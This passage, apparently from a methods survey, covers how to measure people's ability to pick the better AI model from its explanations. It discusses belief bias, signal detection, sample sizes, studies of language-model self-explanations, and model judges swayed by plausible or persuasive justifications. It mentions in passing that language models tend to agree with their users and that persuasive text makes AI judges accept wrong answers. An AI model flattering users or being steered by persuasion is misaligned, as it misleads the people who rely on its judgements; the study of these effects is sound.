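$$P(\text{choose aligned} \mid \text{it is better}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b+d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P(\text{choose aligned} \mid \text{it is worse}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b-d}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. For 95% and 70%, the values of $x$ are 1.645 and 0.524. Solving the two equations gives

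$$d = \frac{1.645-0.524}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.79, \qquad b = \frac{1.645+0.524}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.53.$$

The bonus for looking familiar is nearly twice the average advantage of being better, so it usually wins when the two conflict.

A study using only pairs of the first kind could not estimate the bonus. If its researchers assumed no bonus, they would report a sensitivity of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.645$, or about 2.33. The table compares this group with three others.

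| How people choose | Choose aligned when better | Choose aligned when worse | Correct overall | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By familiarity, with no ability | 95% | 95% | 50% | 0 | 2.33 |
| As in the invented experiment | 95% | 70% | 62.5% | 0.79 | 1.53 |
| With the same ability but no bias | 71% | 29% | 71% | 0.79 | 0 |
| With high ability and no bias | 95% | 5% | 95% | 2.33 | 0 |

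Three of the four groups look identical on pairs in which the aligned model is better, and the newsgroup experiment had only such pairs.

The calculation assumes that both kinds of pair are equally difficult. If the gap in performance is larger when the aligned model is better, some of the apparent bias will be due to a difference in difficulty.

### Accuracy gaps that only measure preference

Reporting that people were right 95% of the time on one kind of pair and 30% on the other is no substitute for this calculation, because the gap of 65 percentage points only restates how often people chose the aligned model. They chose it in 82.5% of all pairs, and $2 \times 82.5 - 100 = 65$.

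Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, found the same mistake in brain-imaging research on syllogisms. Those studies compared accuracy on congruent problems, where logic and belief point to the same answer, with accuracy on incongruent ones, where they conflict. In the data that Rotello and Heit use as an example, people accepted these shares of conclusions as valid:

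| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 86% | 68% |
| Invalid argument | 61% | 32% |

The congruent problems are the valid believable ones and the invalid unbelievable ones, so accuracy on them is the average of 86% and 68%, or 77%. Accuracy on the incongruent problems is the average of 68% and 39%, or about 54%. Rotello and Heit show algebraically that the two accuracies can be equal only if people accept believable and unbelievable conclusions equally often.

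They also produced such a gap using problems with no believable or unbelievable content. They told one group that 85% of the conclusions were valid and another that 15% were, although half were valid in both cases. Treating the first group's answers as the "believable" ones gave accuracies of 74% and 44%. The gap arose entirely because one group was more willing to say "valid".

### Is belief bias a response bias?

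The psychologists' dispute over whether belief changes reasoning or only readiness to accept a conclusion is partly about how to measure reasoning ability. In the table above, validity changed acceptance by 25 percentage points for believable conclusions and by 36 points for unbelievable ones. Many theorists took differences like this as evidence that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions, perhaps because they examine them more carefully.

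Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) argued that the difference came from measuring ability in percentage points. On the signal detection scale, the two sensitivities are 0.80 and 0.94, which are much closer. (Each person judged one argument at a time, so there is no division by $\sqrt{2}$.) Using confidence ratings as well as yes-or-no answers, Dube et al. concluded that belief had no effect on ability and only biased responses, with people setting a lower threshold for accepting believable conclusions.

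Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that belief bias is more than a response bias. They also pointed out that the signal detection model cannot distinguish a lower threshold from a change in how strong the arguments seem. If every believable argument seemed stronger, whether valid or not, people would accept more of them without moving their threshold, and the percentages would be the same as if they had lowered it.

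Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) tried to separate these two explanations in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*. In one experiment, 38 students judged both believable and unbelievable arguments. In another, 40 students saw only believable arguments and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. If believable arguments merely seem stronger, each group should adjust its threshold to the arguments it saw, and both should accept about the same share. Instead, the group with believable arguments accepted more, and the effects matched those in the first experiment. Stephens and colleagues concluded that belief changes the threshold, and titled the journal version *Belief bias is response bias* (2019).

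That conclusion depends on the students adjusting their threshold. A student who used a fixed threshold from everyday life would accept more believable arguments under either explanation.

*Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets* (Winiger, Singmann and Kellen, 2018) used a different model, in which a person either works out the correct answer or learns nothing and guesses. Its 354 participants each judged eight syllogisms and could answer "I don't know". When they guessed, they said "valid" about 70% of the time for believable conclusions and 40% for unbelievable ones. The evidence on whether belief also affected reasoning was inconclusive.

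The guessing and signal detection models give different estimates of how often people would have been right without their preference for the aligned model. Under the guessing model, people in the invented experiment worked out which model was better in 25% of pairs and chose the aligned model in about 93% of the rest. Without their preference, they would still have been right 62.5% of the time, because guesses in a balanced set of pairs are right half the time. The signal detection model gives 71%, because it assumes that people have some information about every pair and that their preference sometimes overrides it.

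Other results suggest that belief affects ability only sometimes. *The SDT model of belief bias* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2013) found that believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not simple ones. According to Rotello and Heit, the effect also depended on higher cognitive ability and unlimited time.

### What each view predicts for model selection

All three views predict that people will choose the aligned model too often, but for different reasons:

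- If belief is a response bias, people can judge familiar and unfamiliar models equally well but demand less of the familiar ones.
- If familiar reasons seem stronger, people are sincerely more impressed by a model that offers them, whether or not it generalises.
- If belief affects reasoning, people examine familiar reasons less carefully and become worse at finding faults in them.

Choices between an aligned model and an unfamiliar one cannot separate the first two views, because both amount to the same bonus, $b$. Researchers could adapt Stephens and colleagues' test by having separate groups rate single models, with one group seeing only familiar-looking models and the other only odd ones. A response bias would make the first group approve more models, both good and bad. If familiar reasons only seem stronger, the groups should approve similar numbers, as long as people adjust their standards.

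The third view is easier to test, using pairs in which both models look equally familiar or equally odd. A preference for familiar models cannot favour either model in such a pair. If people judge the familiar pairs less accurately than odd pairs with the same gaps in performance, familiarity has affected their ability to judge. This possibility matters most when all the candidates come from competent developers, since they may all look sensible.

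Showing two models side by side might reduce belief bias. Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, asked people which of two syllogisms was valid and found no belief bias in their first two experiments, where both syllogisms were fully visible. They did find effects of belief in later experiments, where people could view only one set of premises at a time. The benefit may not carry over to choosing between models, because highlights, unlike syllogisms, don't contain everything needed for the right answer.

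### Confidence ratings and "no preference"

Confidence ratings can help separate ability from bias, but only if researchers don't combine them with correctness in a single score. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did combine them, adding a point for a right answer and subtracting one for a wrong answer, or half a point each way if the person wasn't confident. Someone who is right 60% of the time and never confident averages 0.1 points, the same as someone who is right 55% of the time and always confident. If the points earned money, people would do best by claiming confidence whenever they thought they were even slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

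A better use of the ratings is to look at how choices change with the standard of confidence. Suppose that people in the invented experiment also say whether they are sure. The signal detection model might then predict these figures:

| Answers that count as choosing the aligned model | When it is better | When it is worse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sure choices of it | 72.4% | 30% | 42.4 points |
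| All choices of it | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Everything except sure choices of the other model | 99.2% | 90% | 9.2 points |

Sensitivity is about 0.79 in every row, although the difference in percentage points shrinks from 42 to 9. A plot of such pairs of percentages is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If people are always sure when they have worked out the answer, the guessing model predicts a constant difference of 25 points, which would make the plot a straight line. But people may work out the answer and still say they are unsure, so a curved plot does not show which model is right. Winiger and colleagues used a third answer instead of confidence ratings partly to avoid this problem.

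Participants should choose first and then rate their confidence. Stephens and colleagues did this with a scale from 50 (guessing) to 100 (certain). In their model, the rating is a second step based on a noisier version of the evidence behind the choice, plus anything that occurs to the person between choosing and rating. Researchers who want to pay people for honest ratings can use the Brier rule. Someone who gives a probability $q$ of being right earns $1-(1-q)^2$ if the choice is right and $1-q^2$ if it is wrong. A person who thinks the probability is 60% earns the most on average by saying 60%.

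A "no preference" answer is useful because it separates people who are guessing from people who disagree, but it makes accuracy harder to summarise. Suppose people using one explanation method choose correctly in 30 pairs and wrongly in 10, and have no preference in 60. With another method, they choose correctly in 65 and wrongly in 35. The first method looks better if we ignore the undecided pairs (75% against 65%) and worse if we count half of them as correct (60% against 65%). The second calculation is closer to a deployment decision in which someone must choose, but researchers should report all three counts.

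Payment affects how often people answer "I don't know". Winiger and colleagues paid a bonus to anyone who was right on at least 66% of the problems they answered "yes" or "no". A person could therefore have earned the bonus by answering only the easiest problem, though people rarely chose "I don't know". Researchers could also ask undecided participants to guess. If most of them pick the aligned model, that is direct evidence of a preference that has little to do with ability.

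### How many choices a study needs

Small effects require far more choices than most of these studies collected. Suppose that people really choose the better model 55% of the time, and the researchers want an 80% chance (80% power) of a result that differs significantly from 50%. With the usual two-sided 5% threshold, the number of independent choices they need is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55-0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780.$$

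Choices by the same person are not independent, because one misunderstanding can affect many of them. If each person makes $m$ choices and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of choices is multiplied by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 30 choices per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 29 \times 0.1 = 3.9$. The study would then need about 3,050 choices from 102 people.

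Asking each person to make fewer choices is more efficient. With ten choices each, the design effect is only 1.9, so about 1,490 choices from 149 people would be enough. People may also think harder about each choice. Winiger and colleagues gave each person eight syllogisms, partly because they doubted that participants in earlier studies had made a proper effort on 32 to 64.

The same calculation applies to the 0.52 from the reading-comprehension experiment. If its 360 or so judgements, from about 12 people, were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.47 to 0.57. With the design effect of 3.9, they carry about as much information as 92 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.42 to 0.62. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, because González and colleagues do not report one.

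The wider interval includes 0.60, the earlier rough estimate of how well people might have done from the models' answers alone. The result is therefore compatible with integrated gradients having made no difference or having done moderate harm, but not with the 0.85 that people achieved with gradients. The interval for that score, on the same assumption, is about 0.78 to 0.92.

### Differences between people and between examples

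A design effect corrects the margin of error, but averaging people with different preferences can still understate their ability. Suppose one person behaves as in the invented experiment, choosing the aligned model in 95% of pairs when it is better and 70% when it is worse. Another prefers unfamiliar models just as strongly and chooses the aligned one in 30% and 5% of those pairs. Both have a sensitivity of 0.79. Their averages are 62.5% and 37.5%, which give a sensitivity of only 0.45 and no bias.

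A model with random effects avoids this by estimating how much people and examples vary. Write $P_{ij}$ for the probability that person $i$ chooses the aligned model on example $j$, and $s_j$ for a marker that is ½ if the aligned model is better and −½ if it is worse. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(P_{ij}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_j + u_i + w_i s_j + v_j.$$

The average preference for the aligned model is $\beta_0$, and the average sensitivity is $\beta_1/\sqrt{2}$. In the invented experiment, they would be 1.08 and 0.79. The other terms are random effects. Person $i$ may have an unusually strong preference ($u_i$) or unusual ability ($w_i$), and the highlights in example $j$ may make the aligned model especially attractive ($v_j$).

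A random-effects model also works for people who give few answers. If someone chose the aligned model in all 15 pairs where it was better, calculating that person's sensitivity separately would give an infinite value. The random-effects model gives a more plausible estimate because it also uses everyone else's answers.

González and colleagues averaged the answers to each question before comparing the methods. This accounts for differences in difficulty between questions, but not for the fact that each person answered 30 questions.

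Random effects for examples let researchers generalise to other inputs, but not to other models. All the judgements behind the 0.52 concern the same two networks, and collecting more of them would still leave a sample of one model pair. To estimate how an explanation method performs on model pairs in general, researchers need to test many pairs and include a random effect for the pair as well.

### Testing whether difficulty changes which method is better

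González and colleagues tested the difference between the methods separately for each rival, and it was significant only for MEDIUM. This does not show that the difference depended on the rival, because two similar results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

Suppose a new method improves accuracy by 10 percentage points on easy pairs and 7 points on subtle ones, each with a standard error of 4.9 points. The first improvement is significant (p = 0.04) and the second is not (p = 0.15). But the improvements differ by only 3 points, with a standard error of 6.9, so there is no good evidence that the method helps more on easy pairs than on subtle ones.

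Researchers should test this difference between differences, called the interaction, directly. In the 2021 experiment, integrated gradients did better than gradients by 0.06 against LOW and worse by 0.33 against MEDIUM, so the interaction is 0.39. If each person took part in only one condition and the correlation was again 0.1, the 95% interval for the interaction is about 0.24 to 0.54. The interval would reach zero only if the correlation were about 0.9. González and colleagues were therefore very probably right that the comparison between methods depended on the rival, although they did not report a test of the interaction.

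Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. An increase from 50% to 60% is larger than one from 90% to 95% in percentage points, but smaller on the signal detection scale. The 2021 interaction does not depend on the scale, because integrated gradients did at least as well as gradients against LOW and much worse against MEDIUM, and no change of scale can make the difference between the two methods constant.

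## Judging language models from the reasons they give

A language model can explain its answers in its own words, either by reasoning step by step before answering or by justifying the answer afterwards. These explanations are nearly always fluent and relevant, whether or not the answer is right, so readers can learn less about the model from a sensible-looking explanation than they otherwise might.

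Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute this plausibility partly to training, which rewards coherent and helpful responses, and partly to models' tendency to agree with their users. Weak models with similar training are likely to sound sensible too. As an invented example, suppose that explanations look right to a reader for 95% of models that generalise and 90% of those that fail. If half of all candidates generalise, a model whose explanations look right has only a 51% chance of generalising. Given one model of each kind, and guessing when the two look equally good, people would choose correctly 52.5% of the time. Good explanations therefore do little to help people choose between models when nearly every model can produce them.

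Faithfulness is also harder to check, because the usual test of erasing words is less reliable for language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing it has been erased, because it can fall back on general knowledge. It may also change its answer because of a missing comma. Asking for an explanation can change the answer too.

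### Following the steps in reasoning text

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influence later ones. The researchers deleted one sentence from the reasoning and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted one had influenced it. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random variation could not have caused the change.

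The texts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had both correctly solved 15 school arithmetic problems. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Participants had to find the earlier sentence that influenced "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader might well choose another option, which restated the problem, including the length of each sprint. But deleting that restatement made no difference, presumably because the length was still available in the problem itself.

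The 80 participants, all with university degrees, each answered 50 such questions with four options. They also saw how the later sentence would begin without the influential sentence. On average, they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. People who took longer, had a scientific background or had more experience of AI did no better.

Combining people's answers helped somewhat. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, and that option was right on ten (40%). (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Someone guessing would get at least ten right about 7% of the time. The most popular answer was also right on 40% of all 50 questions, which is less likely to happen by chance.

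People were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% of the time about Qwen3-32B's, where they did worse than if they had guessed. Each figure is based on about 25 questions, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference. The models' accuracy doesn't explain it, because both had solved every problem.

The test measures influence on the next sentence rather than on the final answer. Without "let me break this down", the model began a different sentence, but it may well have reached the same total. Readers who cannot trace such changes might still notice a wrong number or a false assumption that would make the answer wrong. But the result shows that the order of a written argument is not a reliable record of how the model produced it.

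### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation that misreports how a model works might still help people predict what it will do. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* with 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

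Language models wrote three sets of follow-up questions freely. The other four sets contain the original question with particular changes, such as "all" replaced with "some". The table shows how often people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly. Each figure is based on 100 predictions.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
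| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Adds a condition meant to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word for quantity or degree | 82% | 84% |

With explanations, people's overall accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gains for particular question types are even less certain. Practice could also have contributed, because the phase with explanations came second. People's confidence in their ability to predict GPT-4 rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

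Participants' comments show how explanations could help or mislead. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to infer GPT-4's answer on whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

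For someone choosing a model, the increase in confidence may matter more than the small gain in accuracy, because a person who feels they understand a model may stop testing it too early.

### What model judges gain from explanations

Researchers often use language models as judges in place of people because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Hong and Roth gave their prediction task to two language model judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. But unlike the human participants, the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer.

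In one condition, the weaker judge predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5, with and without reading GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. The judge made a prediction for 44% of questions without the reasoning and 77% with it. The accuracy of the predictions it made rose only from 81% to 85%. Most of the judge's 30-point overall gain therefore came from answering more often, so that gain is not comparable with the two-point gain for people.

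The judges were also poor substitutes for these participants. On the questions that people answered, the judges' predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, while random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time. People gained most when a follow-up question added background facts, but with GPT-4's explanations, the weaker judge gained least on those questions.

Hong and Roth compared explanation types using the model judges. Explanations written after an answer helped the weaker judge by 31.5 points and the stronger judge by 15.6, slightly more than step-by-step reasoning, which helped them by 30.2 and 14.9.

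*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), another study by the same researchers, found a much larger difference. It compared models' own explanations with attributions put into words. The task was to predict how three small language models would answer a second question about a passage, after seeing their answer to a first. The attribution method altered parts of the passage and measured the effect on the first answer. A fixed template then turned the result into text, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence.

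There were 1,204 pairs of questions and no human participants. The table shows how much each kind of explanation improved the judge's accuracy, with the range across the three models.

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most important sentence, in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most important sentence and words, in a template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
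| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most important words, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluency did not make an explanation more useful here. The rewritten attributions read more naturally than the templates but helped much less than a plain statement of the most important sentence. Justifications written after the answer were also fluent and helped little.

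The step-by-step reasoning may have helped mainly by explaining the passage. In one example, the judge had to predict a model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The judge read in the model's reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and so correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Any careful reader of the passage could have noticed this mismatch.

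Hong and Roth tested whether one model's reasoning helps predict other models' answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much. Information that predicts every model's answers equally well cannot help people choose between them, so the 24.0-point gain greatly overstates how useful the reasoning would be for comparing models.

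### Written explanations of chest X-rays

A written explanation may persuade people to accept an AI's wrong advice. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues studied this in *Fool Me Once?* (2024) with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

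Participants saw 20 images in each of four conditions: with no explanation, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The researchers told them that each condition used a different AI model, but all the suggestions came from the same classifier and were right 70% of the time. Differences in how much participants relied on the suggestions therefore came from the explanations.

Written explanations led participants to rely on the AI too much. Adding a heatmap reduced this overreliance, and text with a heatmap was the most useful kind of explanation. The heatmap may have helped by letting participants check whether the text described the part of the X-ray that the classifier had used.

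The written explanations came from a model that had learned from radiologists' reports. It generated each explanation to fit the finding that it had already predicted, so a wrong suggestion could come with a professional-sounding reason. Three radiologists rated the factual accuracy of each explanation from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| | Suggestion wrong | Suggestion right |
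|---|---|---|
| Explanation less accurate | Revealing: its errors expose the wrong suggestion | Confusing: its errors cast doubt on a good suggestion |
| Explanation more accurate | Misleading: it makes a wrong suggestion convincing | Convincing: it supports a good suggestion |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly. Participants who saw an explanation tended to accept the suggestion. This suggests that factually sound explanations may make a model's wrong conclusions harder to reject, so developers who try to make explanations more accurate should also check the explanations the model gives when it is wrong.

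### Judges that accept more of everything

Model judges are also vulnerable to plausible explanations. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models that can read images. The judges saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answers the same and varied only the explanations, which were plain justifications, step-by-step reasoning, or arguments that used persuasion techniques. The table shows the average share of answers that the judges rejected.

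| | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Ordinary explanations misled the judges about as much as deliberate persuasion. They also made judges accept more correct answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and did not reflect most of the change in the judges' decisions.

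Signal detection theory separates judges' ability to tell good answers from bad ones (sensitivity) from their willingness to accept answers. Based on the average rates in the table, the judges' sensitivity is about 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with plain justifications. Cai and colleagues found no clear change in sensitivity across the judges, but they did find a significant shift towards acceptance. As with belief bias in people, this shift could mean that the judges lowered their standards or that every answer seemed more convincing.

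Generic text that could accompany any answer made judges slightly more likely to reject answers, so extra text alone did not cause the shift. Two of the six proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw plausible explanations, although Luna was misled in a separate test with other images. Telling judges to be conservative helped them reject more wrong answers on average, but some improved a great deal and others not at all.

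This matters when a judge's scores determine which model looks better. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B answers 60%. At the average rates in the table, a judge would accept 72.9% of A's answers and 69.1% of B's if neither model gave explanations. If both gave plain justifications, A would still be ahead, with 84.0% accepted to B's 80.6%. But if only B gave them, B would look better, with 80.6% accepted to A's 72.9%. A fair comparison should therefore show explanations from both models or from neither, and include answers known to be wrong.

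### Preferring the clearer reasoning

*Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) is the closest of these studies to a choice between models. Pal, Bau and Singh asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to read solutions to medical calculation problems and rank the reasoning by how understandable it was. The solutions came from two individual models, GPT-OSS-20B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, and from two combinations of models that built up their reasoning sentence by sentence.

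Participants found DAPO-Qwen-32B's reasoning significantly clearer than GPT-OSS-20B's, but DAPO-Qwen-32B was no more accurate. On 100 problems of this kind, it was right 41% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 43%. Someone who took clarity as a sign of ability would therefore have been misled.

Pal and colleagues also gave each source's reasoning to five models and recorded how often the models reached the same answer. People's ratings were more closely related to this agreement than to accuracy. That could be because clear reasoning leads any reader to the same conclusion, right or wrong. However, the relationship is uncertain because there were only four sources.

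None of these studies asked people which of two language models would perform better in use, so their evidence about that choice is indirect. A direct test would need the matched pairs and control groups described earlier. It should also separate the effect of a model's reasons from that of its writing style. Having a third model rewrite both sets of explanations in one style might help, but researchers would need to check that it kept the useful details.

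### Expecting the wrong abilities

People also choose which tasks to give a language model, often after seeing it do something else. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalisation function" for the way people extend such observations to new questions. Someone who sees a model answer a university physics question may expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but infer nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

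To measure these expectations, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them its answer to another question and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. If $f$ is the model, $x$ the first question and $x'$ the other one, the change in belief is

$$\Delta(x \mid x', f) = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f),$$

where each $b$ is the person's estimated probability of a correct answer. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to tracking the positions of football players.

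Most random pairs of questions produced no change in belief, so the researchers trained a BERT model to find pairs that would. Its predictions suggest that people respond more to mistakes than to successes. On random pairs, the average predicted probability of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one.

These expectations explain how a more capable model can do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that A is good only for arithmetic, but assumes that B can do all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, the results would be:

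| | Questions assigned | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Model B | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |

B is at least as good as A on every question, but less accurate on the questions people give it. In general, accuracy in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x)),$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of the model's work that consists of question $x$, and $t$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A benchmark keeps the questions the same for every model, whereas here they depend on what people believe about each one.

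Lower accuracy does not always make B the worse choice, because B gives 100 more correct answers than A as well as 100 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the two models are equally valuable. A is better only if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to eight language models. If users relied on a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. If they required 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in answers that turn out to be wrong.

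The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the argument for it. The high-threshold scores were very close and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs in this part of the study were BERT's predictions rather than people's own answers. Newer models have since replaced all eight models tested, and people's expectations may have changed as they gained experience, so the ranking is now of historical interest.

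Participants in this study saw a model's answers but not its reasons. Explanations could make their expectations more accurate by revealing a gap, such as a method that works for one kind of calculus problem but not another. But if explanations mainly make people more confident, as they did with Hong and Roth's volunteers, people may give a model more of the tasks it cannot do.

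## From a preferred model to a deployment decision

A model that makes fewer mistakes can still do more harm, so choosing the model that will perform better does not settle which one to deploy. A reviewer's preference is useful at this stage mainly as a guide to what to test.

### Weighing errors by harm

Suppose model A is wrong on 4% of cases and model B on 6%. Some of these errors are severe: 0.5% of all cases for A and 0.1% for B. If an ordinary error costs 1 unit and a severe one costs 100, the expected losses per case are

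$$\text{A: } 0.035 \times 1 + 0.005 \times 100 = 0.535, \qquad \text{B: } 0.059 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100 = 0.159.$$

A makes a third fewer errors than B but does more than three times as much damage. People may disagree about whether a severe error is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, but they don't need to settle the exact figure. The two models do equal damage when a severe error is six times as bad, so B is safer at any higher ratio.

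Asking which model "performs better" does not measure which is safer to deploy. The correct answer to that question is A, so an experimenter would mark a participant wrong for choosing B because of A's severe errors. Asking about harm would help, but people may not see the severe errors. A random sample of 30 cases has a 14% chance of including at least one severe error by A and a 3% chance of including one by B. Reviewers should therefore know how harmful each kind of error is, and see extra cases where an error would be severe.

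The train-and-bus experiment included questions of this kind. Im and colleagues asked participants which model they would deploy if the company most wanted to avoid false alarms, or most wanted to avoid missing a bus or train. The main results do not show whether participants took the company's priority into account, because they combine these answers with those about individual images.

### Turning a preference into tests

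Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that detect arthritis in knee X-rays. A reviewer distrusts model A because its heatmaps highlight a tag that some hospitals put in the corner of the image. The hospital could proceed like this:

1. Before showing any explanations, ask each reviewer what a good model should rely on and which errors would be severe.
2. Show the explanations, and restate each suspicion as a claim about a feature and its effect on the answer.
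3. Add the feature to some inputs, remove it from others, and measure how often each model's answer changes.
4. Test both models on data that differ from the training data in the ways expected in use.
5. Choose a model, and record what later evidence would overturn the choice.

The first step matters because explanations can change what people find plausible. If a reviewer expected a good model to use the gap between the bones, but decides after seeing a heatmap that the texture of the thigh bone is a sensible sign too, the record will show that the heatmap changed her mind. She may have learned something or merely been persuaded, so the hospital could ask a doctor who has not seen the heatmap whether texture is a sensible sign. The record also shows when reviewers share a belief, which matters because five people who reject a model for contradicting the same textbook rule provide little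 more evidence than one.

The claim that model A "looks at the wrong things" is too vague to test, but the hospital can test whether adding the tag to an untagged X-ray often changes A's answer from "healthy" to "arthritis". The spurious score described earlier measures this. The hospital should decide in advance how many changed answers it would accept, or it may be tempted to excuse whatever number it finds.

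Suppose the hospital adds the tag to 200 X-rays that A called healthy. If 60 answers change, A relies on the tag, whatever its heatmaps show. If none change, the true rate of changed answers is probably below 1.5%, because the upper 95% limit after no changes in $n$ trials is about $3/n$. The hospital should also try a meaningless mark of the same size, since any unfamiliar mark might change A's answers. Model B needs the same tests, because it may rely on the tag even if its heatmaps don't highlight it.

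Removing a feature can be harder than adding one, because other traces of it may remain. Some features also affect the whole input. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. The hospital can't cover that up as it could a tag, so it would need images from a different scanner, preferably of similar patients.

Whether the feature will stop being predictive is a separate question, and Adebayo and colleagues note that answering it ultimately takes expertise in the subject. In this case, someone has to know how the new hospital uses its tags.

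Testing on shifted data can also reveal faults that nobody suspected. The hospital might test on X-rays from a place that supplied no training data, and count severe errors separately from ordinary ones. If A does well on these X-rays but changes its answers when someone adds a tag, it may have done well because the test hospital doesn't use tags. The hospital should find out whether its own X-rays will have tags before it relies on the good result.

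The last step is to turn the choice into a forecast that can be tested. If the hospital deploys B expecting severe errors in 0.1% of cases, it might agree to reconsider after finding four or more in the first 1,000 cases. That would happen only about 2% of the time if B performed as expected, but nearly three quarters of the time if its true rate was 0.5%. The rule works only if doctors check the cases carefully enough to find the severe errors.

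### When an odd explanation should block release

A model with an odd explanation may still be sound, so evaluators should normally test it further before rejecting it. Whether to hold it back in the meantime depends on how likely it is to fail and how much harm a failure would do.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model is faulty. Releasing a sound model brings a benefit $G$, and releasing a faulty one does harm $H$. Release is better than holding the model back when

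$$(1-p)\,G > p\,H, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{G}{G+H}.$$

If a faulty model would do ten times as much harm as a sound one does good, the highest acceptable probability of a fault is 1/11, or about 9%. If 5% of similar models are faulty, this one would normally be acceptable. But if its explanations look odd, the odds of a fault are multiplied by four, using the rates in the earlier Bayesian example. This raises the probability of a fault to 17%, which is over the limit.

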